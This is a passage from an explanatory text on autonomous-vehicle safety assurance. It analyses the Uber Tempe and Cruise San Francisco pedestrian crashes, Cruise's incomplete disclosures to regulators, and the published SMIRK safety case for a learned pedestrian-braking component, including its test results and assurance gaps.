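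Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company found that the new version would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new software combined several changes, so the simulation cannot show how much each one contributed. The simulation also tested the software on a crash that Uber's engineers already knew about.

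### Automation complacency

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, and her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

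The NTSB treats her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. Research has found the effect in air traffic control and aviation, among other fields. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor more likely to miss the failures that remain.

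Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a test car needs its operator to intervene once in 100 hours, and the operator fails to do so one time in 100. The car then crashes once in 10,000 hours. Engineers improve the software until the car needs intervention only once in 1,000 hours, but the operator, who now has almost nothing to do, fails one time in ten. The car still crashes once in 10,000 hours. Rushby's calculation for runtime monitors does not carry over to human supervisors, because a simple monitor, unlike the operator, does not become less dependable when the main system improves.

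Rare interventions also make it difficult to judge a supervisor. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance award. If a trip requires no intervention, an attentive operator and one who is watching television produce the same driving record. Uber could have told them apart by reviewing video from the camera inside the car, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's. A company could also measure attention directly, for example by staging harmless faults and timing operators' responses.

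Complacency does not fully explain the operator's behaviour. Uber prohibited phone use, and she had placed the phone in the centre console before the trip began. The NTSB calls one of her long looks deliberate. But she was not the only operator to break the phone rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had done so, and the true number may have been higher because Uber usually checked videos only after someone had reported a possible violation.

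Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both tasks to a single operator, who recorded events on a tablet. Uber said that the tablet had simplified the work and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators. A second person might not have noticed Herzberg, but would have made it much harder for the operator to watch a television show undetected.

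### Safety management and oversight

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed three contributing causes, which it attributed to Uber's poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. At the time, Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. The group rarely enforced its drug-testing policy. The operator had never taken a test, even after the crash, although the NTSB found no sign that drugs had affected her.

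The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor. A blood test had found methamphetamine, which may have impaired her judgement. Her behaviour matters for a legal or moral assessment, but it does little to excuse the design, because an automated car has to handle encounters with people who are drunk, confused or very young.

Insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department also contributed to the crash. Seventeen days earlier, the governor had issued an order requiring developers to state in writing that their cars could reach a minimal risk condition, but only if they tested without a person inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it never had to submit anything. Arizona in effect accepted a human operator in place of evidence of safety, without asking how Uber would keep the operator attentive.

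The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, had none for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona have experts review each developer's plan before granting a permit.

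### A crash without a broken part

Investigators found no mechanical defect in the car. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and the system reported no failures during the trip. The software discarded the tracking history, suppressed the braking and sounded the late alert as its engineers had designed it to.

A conventional fault analysis would have found little. Failure modes and effects analysis examines the effects of each component failing, for example the lidar losing power. This method or a fault tree, like the one for the Therac-25, could have produced very low failure probabilities for every sensor and computer in the car without revealing the danger to Herzberg. The factory emergency brake would not have appeared as a failure either, because Uber had switched it off on purpose. Burton and McDermid consider both methods insufficient for such systems. They define a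 "systemic failure" as a failure that arises from interactions among the parts of a system and with its environment, and they include failures of management and regulation.

The vocabulary of SOTIF fits the crash better, because it covers functions that are inadequate although nothing is broken. Several triggering conditions came together:

- A pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, which exposed the missing goal.
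- Her classification kept changing, which exposed the loss of tracking history. She was pushing a bicycle at night, but the NTSB does not establish whether either circumstance caused the changes.
- The system recognised the danger when only hard braking could help, which exposed the rules that delayed and then withheld it.
- The operator had supervised many uneventful trips, which exposed the weakness of relying on her attention.

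Uber already knew that jaywalking was a triggering condition. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Uber relied on the operator to deal with this hazard, but it then removed the second operator and seldom checked whether the remaining one was watching.

### Would an ordinary hazard analysis have been enough?

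One view of the crash is that preventing it required no new theory of safety, because a competent team asking how a car might kill a pedestrian would have listed crossing away from a crosswalk at the start. The record strongly supports this view. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated such crossings when testing in a city. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and noted that more than 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections and nearly 75 per cent in the dark.

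The same analysis should have identified most of the other causes. McDermid and colleagues argue that established principles, such as looking for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems. Uber's design made the operator a single point of failure in any emergency that exceeded its braking limits, and seeing this did not require understanding a neural network.

The argument is weaker for the unstable classification. A hazard analysis could list "the system misclassifies a pedestrian", but it would not show how often this happens or that the class might change several times within a few seconds. Engineers would have needed data for that, perhaps from recordings of earlier jaywalkers. They could still have limited the consequences, for example by requiring the car to slow down for any object moving towards its path, whatever its class.

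The Tempe crash is therefore poor evidence that hazard analysis fails in open contexts. Volvo's kangaroo problem is a better example, because nobody had thought of it, whereas Uber had practised for jaywalkers. The crash shows that the analysis has to start from harmful events on the road and include people and management, because an analysis that starts from broken components would have missed most of what went wrong.

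### Supervised testing since the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problems with oversight, but it had no data on how well they worked.

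Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving group, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. In April 2024, the NTSB closed its recommendation that the group complete a safety management system. By 2026, robotaxi companies were carrying passengers with no one at the wheel, but developers still used human supervisors for testing. The studies of complacency that the NTSB cited date from 1982 to 2010 and come largely from aviation, air traffic control and laboratory simulations. They give good reason to distrust human supervision, but a developer cannot use them to estimate how often its own operators will miss a pedestrian.

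## The Cruise pedestrian dragging in San Francisco, 2023

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing 5th Street and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi had no passengers and, unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, no human operator.

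Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel interviewed Cruise's staff and contractors but no regulators. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its report is heavily redacted (Stanford CIS, 2024).

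### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi and a Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

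| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk | Predicts that she will clear the lane and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | About 15 | She and the Nissan are on course to collide | Does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the robotaxi's path |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Classifies and tracks her only intermittently |
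| −0.25 | 19.1 | She is lying in the lane | Detects occupied space, brakes and steers right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops | Does not accept the location as a stopping place |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 | The robotaxi drags her | Carries out a pullover |
| 5.8 | 7.7 or less | Her legs impede a rear wheel | Detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and starts to stop |
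| 8.8 | 0 | The robotaxi stops for good | Has not identified a person underneath |

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the timelines in the two reports and criticises the robotaxi's driving even before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave the lane in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to respond to anything unexpected.

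Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so software that waited for her to land would have had no time to process what had happened. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier. Exponent nevertheless says the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

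Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. To stop in time, a driver would have had to brake within 2.1 seconds of the first impact, and drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. According to Exponent, however, an alert driver would have noticed hitting her and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

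After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit and where. It treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, so its failure to keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian did not affect this choice, but the location of the impact did.

The software took that location from its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. By then, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The tracking data wrongly placed her beside the robotaxi, so the software registered a side impact. It classed this as less severe than a frontal impact, and its rules called for pulling over (an "outermost lane stop") instead of an emergency stop.

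The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept its position as a place to stop and drove on. If either the estimated impact location or the map had been right, the robotaxi would probably have stayed where it was.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which triggered a mode intended for mechanical malfunctions. That response happened to limit her injuries, since the pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

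### When a minimal risk condition is a hazard

Cruise had designed the pullover to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Leaving the traffic lane reduces the risk that another vehicle will hit the stopped car, and helps keep a stranded robotaxi from blocking an ambulance. San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained about Cruise vehicles obstructing emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision with another car, but it is among the worst things a car can do when a person is underneath it.

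Koopman points out that, despite its name, a minimal risk condition does not have to be the option with the least risk. SAE International's definition requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash. Whether the manoeuvre reduces risk depends on what has just happened. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm from moving in that case, and h the expected harm from staying in the lane when nobody is there. Moving is the better choice only if

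p × H < (1 − p) × h.

If H is 1,000 times h (an invented ratio), p must be below about one in 1,000. It may be that low for most stops, such as those after a computer fault, but this is much harder to justify after a collision with something the software treats as a vulnerable road user.

A safety case for the pullover therefore needs evidence that the system can locate a person it has just hit. This is hard to show because a person close to or under the car is often outside the sensors' view. A human driver, by contrast, has felt the bump, remembers the pedestrian who was there a second earlier, and can get out and look.

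Cruise's remote operators in Arizona connected to the robotaxi within five seconds, but it had started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped, without waiting for them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Such a wait would usually have little downside, though remote operators can also misjudge a scene. One of them saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet the remote team first classified the event as a "minor collision".

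Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. The Tempe crash gives reason to doubt that a safety driver would have prevented the first impact. But even an inattentive person is likely to react after an impact. The distracted operator in Tempe braked 0.7 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, whereas Cruise's robotaxi began its second movement 1.83 seconds after first contact.

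### Learned components and ordinary logic

Exponent identifies one component as learned, a deep-learning model that predicted how other road users would move. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the model's predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. The planning software checked whether those paths conflicted with the robotaxi's own, but not whether they conflicted with each other. The missing check was a gap in the specification, and a more accurate prediction model would not have filled it.

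Losing the woman's track was a failure of perception. Machine learning was probably involved, as it usually is in pedestrian recognition, but the redactions leave this uncertain. Any method would have difficulty tracking her, because she was tumbling off another car and then lay partly hidden from the sensors.

The decision to move appears to have come from ordinary programmed rules, since the published parts of the report describe thresholds, severity levels and a prescribed manoeuvre for each level. If this reading is right, an assessor could have found the rule for side impacts and asked what would happen if the system got the location of the impact wrong. Engineers could also have made the rule safer without improving perception, for example by keeping the car stationary after any collision with a possible pedestrian until a person had checked.

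Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond faults to functional insufficiencies, the subject of SOTIF. A month after the crash, Cruise reported the collision response as a defect to NHTSA, the federal regulator.

### Could Cruise have foreseen it?

According to Koopman, Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Chief executive Kyle Vogt reportedly described the crash as an extremely rare "edge case". Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported that Cruise later estimated that, without a software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just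 over five million miles in total.

Their argument is somewhat persuasive. No team could list every way one road user might throw another into a car's path, and a raised leg and a map error in the same crash would have been very hard to predict.

Koopman replies that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to most dangerous events that other people cause, and that developers' sense of what is realistic should not replace methodical safety engineering. He gives the example of the woman seeing the Nissan and running back into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi had enough information to treat the situation as dangerous, whichever way she moved.

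His reply is even stronger for the second movement. The hazard was that a car might drive with a person underneath, which can follow any collision with a pedestrian or a fallen cyclist. Analysts who started from this hazard would not have needed to foresee the Nissan's part in the crash. An event that is rare per mile also may not be rare for a fleet. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day (an invented figure), Cruise's estimate would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

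### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer wrote in the company's incident channel that the robotaxi appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before the company began briefing officials that day. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging.

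The results varied with the internet connection:

- **NHTSA:** The video kept cutting out. By some accounts, the presenter also paused it after the first impact, took questions and never resumed. Cruise sent NHTSA the file that afternoon.
- **California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV):** Most of the Cruise participants recalled showing the full video, but with interruptions. DMV officials said that it ended at the first stop. Cruise uploaded the file ten days later.
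- **San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments:** The video played properly, and officials immediately asked about the second movement.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the rules required a description of events after the crash. Cruise had made a paralegal primarily responsible for these reports. Its press team kept telling journalists that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior leaders had learned otherwise.

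Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone intended to mislead the regulators. The firm's evidence does include notes from a preparatory meeting that call the dragging the "biggest issue", though, and second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed it. Koopman argues that, whatever the intention, the failure to disclose the dragging probably contributed more to the shutdown of Cruise's operations than the crash did.

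On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of the vehicle's behaviour and an omission that hindered the department's ability to evaluate the vehicles' safety. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. It then recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles, as Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) records. Cruise said the corrected software would have kept the robotaxi stationary. The recall addressed behaviour after a collision, whereas NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians.

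Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In January 2024 the company offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's allegations that it had withheld information. The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

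### Why incomplete reports weaken assurance

Incident reports are one of the few ways to find triggering conditions that developers missed before deployment, but only if they describe what the vehicle did. Cruise's first report to NHTSA described a hit-and-run driver who knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. An analyst who relied on it would have counted the crash correctly but classified it as another driver's fault, and would have had no sign that Cruise's vehicles might drive off with a person underneath.

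Collecting more reports would not correct this kind of error, because the omissions all tend to make the technology look safer. Companies have the strongest motive to leave out details that reflect badly on their own product.

The omission also left an urgent safety decision largely to Cruise, because the DMV, which had the power to stop the cars in California, did not yet know that a decision was needed. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and the cars kept driving with the same collision software for another three weeks.

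## SMIRK and SimLingo: two published safety arguments for learned driving functions

The safety arguments for two research systems, SMIRK and SimLingo, are public, whereas investigators had to reconstruct Uber's and Cruise's safety reasoning after people had been hurt. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that Swedish researchers and engineering companies built in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for its learned component, and the code, data and test reports were published with it. SimLingo is an end-to-end driving model, meaning that one learned model turns camera images into driving actions without separately specified perception and planning parts. It also takes instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) outlines a safety argument for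 it.

### From a braking rule to training data

SMIRK combines a radar with a camera. When the radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision from the object's distance and speed. If this is below 4 seconds, a neural network checks whether the object in the latest camera image is a pedestrian. If it is, and the object passes two further checks, the car brakes as hard as it can. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in 4 seconds.

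Borg and colleagues chose a tiny operational design domain (ODD). The car drives on a single-lane country road with clear markings, between open green fields, in clear daylight. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, which developers produce in six stages:

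1. **Scoping:** decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. **Requirements:** turn these into measurable requirements on the component.
3. **Data:** specify, collect and check the data.
4. **Training:** train the model and test it during development.
5. **Verification:** test it independently on data that played no part in its development.
6. **Deployment:** build the model into the system and test the whole.

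SMIRK's safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The system can violate it by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

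In the second stage, the team turned the duty to brake for pedestrians into a requirement on the learned component, which must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the time to collision is below 4 seconds. No trained network meets this requirement literally, so the team added numerical limits. For example, the component must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy and miss no more than 7 per cent of those within 50 metres. It must also locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres and process at least ten images per second.

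The third stage produced data requirements in four groups, covering relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For completeness, the data must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. For accuracy, the rectangle that marks a pedestrian in an image may be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary. A table in the safety case links each data requirement to the component requirements it supports, which provides some of the traceability that a network's weights cannot.

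The team then generated the data with scripts. The simulator's catalogue offered eight human figures, and each of them walked or ran along 616 routes past a stationary car, which gave 4,928 scenes. Another 100 scenes showed a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road. The team put each figure and each shape into only one of three data sets:

| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
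| Development | Two men and a woman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | A man and a woman | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | A woman, a boy and a male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

### Training the network

SMIRK uses YOLOv5s, a widely available object detector with about 7.5 million parameters. The detector draws a box around each object it classifies as a pedestrian and gives the box a confidence score. The team accepted only boxes with a score of at least 0.448, to limit false detections in the development data to one per 1,000 images.

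Testers judge a predicted box by comparing it with the true box, which the simulator supplies. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a measure called intersection over union. Suppose both boxes are the same size and 40 pixels wide, but the predicted one lies 10 pixels to the side. They share a strip 30 pixels wide and together span 50 pixels, so the result is 0.6. SMIRK's tests require at least 0.5. If the predicted box lies 20 pixels to the side, the result is 20/60, or 0.33, and the tests record a false detection, even though the box is partly on the pedestrian and the car would be right to brake. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers to the project had trouble with this, and recommend training staff in how to interpret the numbers.

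### Rejecting unfamiliar objects

A network trained on pedestrians and very little else can mistake a cone for a person. SMIRK therefore has an out-of-distribution detector, a mechanism that looks for inputs unlike the training data. It is an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it. SMIRK's version cuts out the part of the image inside the pedestrian box, stretches it to a standard shape, reduces it to 1,024 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on familiar images, so it should rebuild these well and unfamiliar ones badly. If x₁ to xₙ are the original values and x′₁ to x′ₙ the rebuilt ones, the error is

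e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

If e is above 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object, does not brake, and leaves the response to the driver. Once rejected, an object stays rejected, whatever later images show. The detector works only for objects at least 10 metres away, because at closer range it could not reliably tell cylinders from people.

The detector examines an object only after the first network has classified it as a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but never cause it. It reduces ghost braking but increases the number of missed pedestrians. This is a strange tradeoff for SMIRK's ODD, because the most obvious danger of sudden braking is a collision with the car behind, and the ODD excludes other traffic.

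The team first gave the detector the whole camera image. That version showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, which would take the car outside its ODD, but a shape on the road had too little effect on the total error. The final version receives only the part of the image containing the object, so it can distinguish cubes from people, but the team did not show that it would detect fog.

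### Test results

Engineers from Infotiv, a project partner that had not worked on the model, tested it on 208,884 verification images. They ran the tests both without and with the out-of-distribution detector:

| Measure | Limit | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
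| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres. During tests of the whole system, the network took at most 52 milliseconds per image, about half the time allowed.

These system tests consisted of 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, which the team then repeated with small random changes. In all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment, and it never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25. In one, it slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before the collision. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at 15.99. This is puzzling because full braking for the one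 second available should have reduced the speed by several metres per second. The test still counted as a success because SMIRK only had to start braking to pass.

Borg and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that the component meets all its requirements. The fourth requirement allows the component to miss the pedestrian more than once in only 1 per cent of five-image sequences, but the tests allowed 3 per cent, and the paper gives no reason for the change. With the detector on, 2.3 per cent of sequences failed. With it off, the component met this requirement but produced twice the permitted number of false detections, so neither version met every requirement as written.

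### The road worker and the average

The detector added 2,762 missed-pedestrian images to the verification results, all within 50 metres. Subtracting the published counts for each figure shows that 2,546 of these images contained the road worker, 203 the boy and 13 the woman. The three figures followed the same routes, so each appears in about 29,000 images within that distance. SMIRK therefore missed the road worker in about 9 per cent of that figure's images, above the 7 per cent limit, although the overall miss rate of 3.2 per cent was well below it.

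This was probably because his work clothes looked unlike anything the three development figures wore. The detector measures how unfamiliar an object looks, which is a poor guide to whether it is a person. Before adding the detector, the team separately examined one group, children, which it considered the most difficult. Their results met the limits within 80 metres.

An average also depends on who is on the road. If the miss rates are 9 per cent for road workers, 0.9 per cent for boys and 0.3 per cent for women, equal numbers of each give an average of 3.4 per cent. Suppose that, at a construction site, nine out of ten pedestrians are road workers and the rest are equally divided between the other two groups. The average is then

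0.9 × 9% + 0.05 × 0.9% + 0.05 × 0.3% ≈ 8.2%,

although nothing about SMIRK has changed.

### Missed images in a row

A braking system can tolerate an occasional missed image if it finds the pedestrian a tenth of a second later. A run of misses is much more dangerous, and an error rate per image does not show how often this happens. With the detector on, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 2 per cent of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, the probability p of a miss would be 0.02 for every image, and the share of five-image sequences with at least two misses would be

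1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴ ≈ 0.4%.

The measured share was 2.3 per cent, about six times as high. The misses cluster, as expected when successive images show the same person.

The five-image requirement was a sensible response to this problem, and it goes further than many published tests of object detectors. But the rule that a rejected object stays rejected undermines it. If the detector rejects the road worker in the first image after the time to collision falls below 4 seconds, SMIRK will not brake for him, however clearly he appears in the next 39 images. The share of encounters in which such a system never brakes would be a more useful measure than the share of images in which it misses someone.

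The system tests measure encounters directly, and SMIRK braked for the road worker in all four of the original scenarios that included him. Four successes are weak evidence, because if SMIRK failed to brake for him in one encounter out of ten, it would still pass all four independent tests about 66 per cent of the time.

### Gaps in the data and the tests

The data cover much of the small ODD but leave out stationary pedestrians. The ODD includes them and the data requirements specify them, but the scripts move every figure at 1 to 4 metres per second. In the published counts for the verification data, walking and running pedestrians add up to the total. Three of the system tests did include a stationary pedestrian, and SMIRK braked in each.

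The team also defined the pedestrians in the ODD from the simulator's catalogue. All the children are boys, and nobody uses a wheelchair or, like Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, pushes a bicycle. The robustness requirement covers only upright people, so it leaves out someone lying in the road, as the woman in San Francisco was after the first impact. These omissions are defensible in the simulator, where nobody else can appear, but they would become gaps as soon as the system drove on a public road.

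The system tests have a similar problem. The team listed six pedestrian appearances, five walking directions and several other variables, which gave 2,430 combinations. To reduce the number of tests, it used pairwise testing, which aims to cover every pair of values at least once. Its 25 scenarios cannot do this, although the team says they do, because six appearances and five directions already form 30 pairs. One missing pair is the road worker starting in the middle of the road. The 13 tests with shapes also leave out a stationary object in the road, although the test plan lists that possibility and traffic cones are usually stationary.

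These mistakes are easy to find because the team published everything. They also show how difficult it is to make sure that safety checks are done properly. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, and separate engineers ran the verification, but they all belonged to the same project. The first three authors decided in a final meeting that two of the requirement tests had been passed. An inspector outside the project might have noticed that a limit had changed from 1 to 3 per cent.

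### From the simulator to the road

Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their simulator produced the training images, the test images and the correct answers, so a flaw in how it draws people would affect all three and not show up in the results. The background hardly varies apart from moving clouds. A real camera would also capture trees, postboxes and deer, which the network was barely trained to tell from people. About 2 per cent of the development images contain no pedestrian, and most of these show an empty road.

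The radar is also simplified, with every pedestrian reflecting it in the same way and every shape reflecting it like a sphere. The team acknowledges that more realistic reflections might have changed the system test results. It also cites its own earlier finding that very similar test scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators, so results from a simulator and a real road are unlikely to agree more closely.

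The team expects its requirements to carry over to real vehicles better than its data and deployment evidence will. That is plausible for a requirement such as finding pedestrians within 80 metres. A developer could reuse the structure of the argument but would have to replace most of the evidence in it.

### Assurance claim points

A safety case can look complete while some of its steps rest on little more than the authors' word. In 2011 Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed marking such steps as assurance claim points. At each point, the developer has to supply a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the step, identifies the remaining doubts and explains why they are small enough to accept. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes three types:

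- **Asserted context:** the background information is valid.
- **Asserted solution:** the evidence is valid and trustworthy.
- **Asserted inference:** the reasoning from the evidence to the claim is sound.

SMIRK's safety case does not use this method, but applying it shows where the argument is weakest:

| Step in SMIRK's argument | Type | Support | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catalogue represents the pedestrians in the ODD | Context | An analysis of the catalogue | A comparison with people on real roads |
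| The numerical limits make the braking safe enough | Inference | Inspections and a feasibility study | A link to an acceptable rate of injury |
| The verification results are valid | Solution | Separate testers and new figures | Standing pedestrians and a reason for the 3 per cent limit |
| Rejecting unfamiliar objects reduces risk | Inference | Fewer false detections | A comparison with the harm from extra missed pedestrians |

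The numerical limits deserve the most doubt. Borg and colleagues took the figure of 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that their system could reach it. That check shows that the target is achievable, but not that a system which reaches it is safe. Even perfect test results would only show that the component meets a limit nobody has justified.

Burton and Herd apply the method to pedestrian recognition in general and raise similar doubts about out-of-distribution detection. Engineers can define an unfamiliar input only if they can define a familiar one, which is difficult without a full description of what counts as a pedestrian. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so it is hard to measure how well a detector catches them, and engineers may not know how many of a network's errors they cause. SMIRK's evidence comes from a few geometric shapes, one of which, the cylinder,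 the team had already used in development. Success with cubes and pyramids is weak evidence that the detector would also flag a deer as unfamiliar.

Burton and Herd suggest, as one remedy, simplifying the requirement so that the system has to detect all obstacles, human or not. This would suit SMIRK. The cubes in its tests are solid objects on a collision course, and most drivers would want the car to brake for them. Braking for a cube counts as ghost braking in SMIRK because its designers assumed that other systems in the car would handle non-human obstacles. Under a broader requirement, the car would have much less need to tell a road worker from a cube, although it would still need to ignore harmless objects such as a plastic bag.

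Burton and Herd also note that a measured error rate usually gives each test image the same weight, whereas the actual rate depends on how often each situation occurs on the road. They call the difference an assurance gap, and it affects every test of this kind. Collecting more images of the same kind makes the measured rate more precise but does not close the gap. To close it, developers need evidence about conditions on the road, some of which they can obtain only after deployment. Burton and Herd therefore want developers to keep updating the safety argument while the system is in service, and to restrict or withdraw the system if new observations contradict the argument.

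### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

SMIRK's developers worked before car makers had an international document on the safety of learned components. ISO published one in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, to errors that arise from training and data. Like AMLAS, it covers safety requirements, data, testing and the assurance argument, and it also covers monitoring after release.

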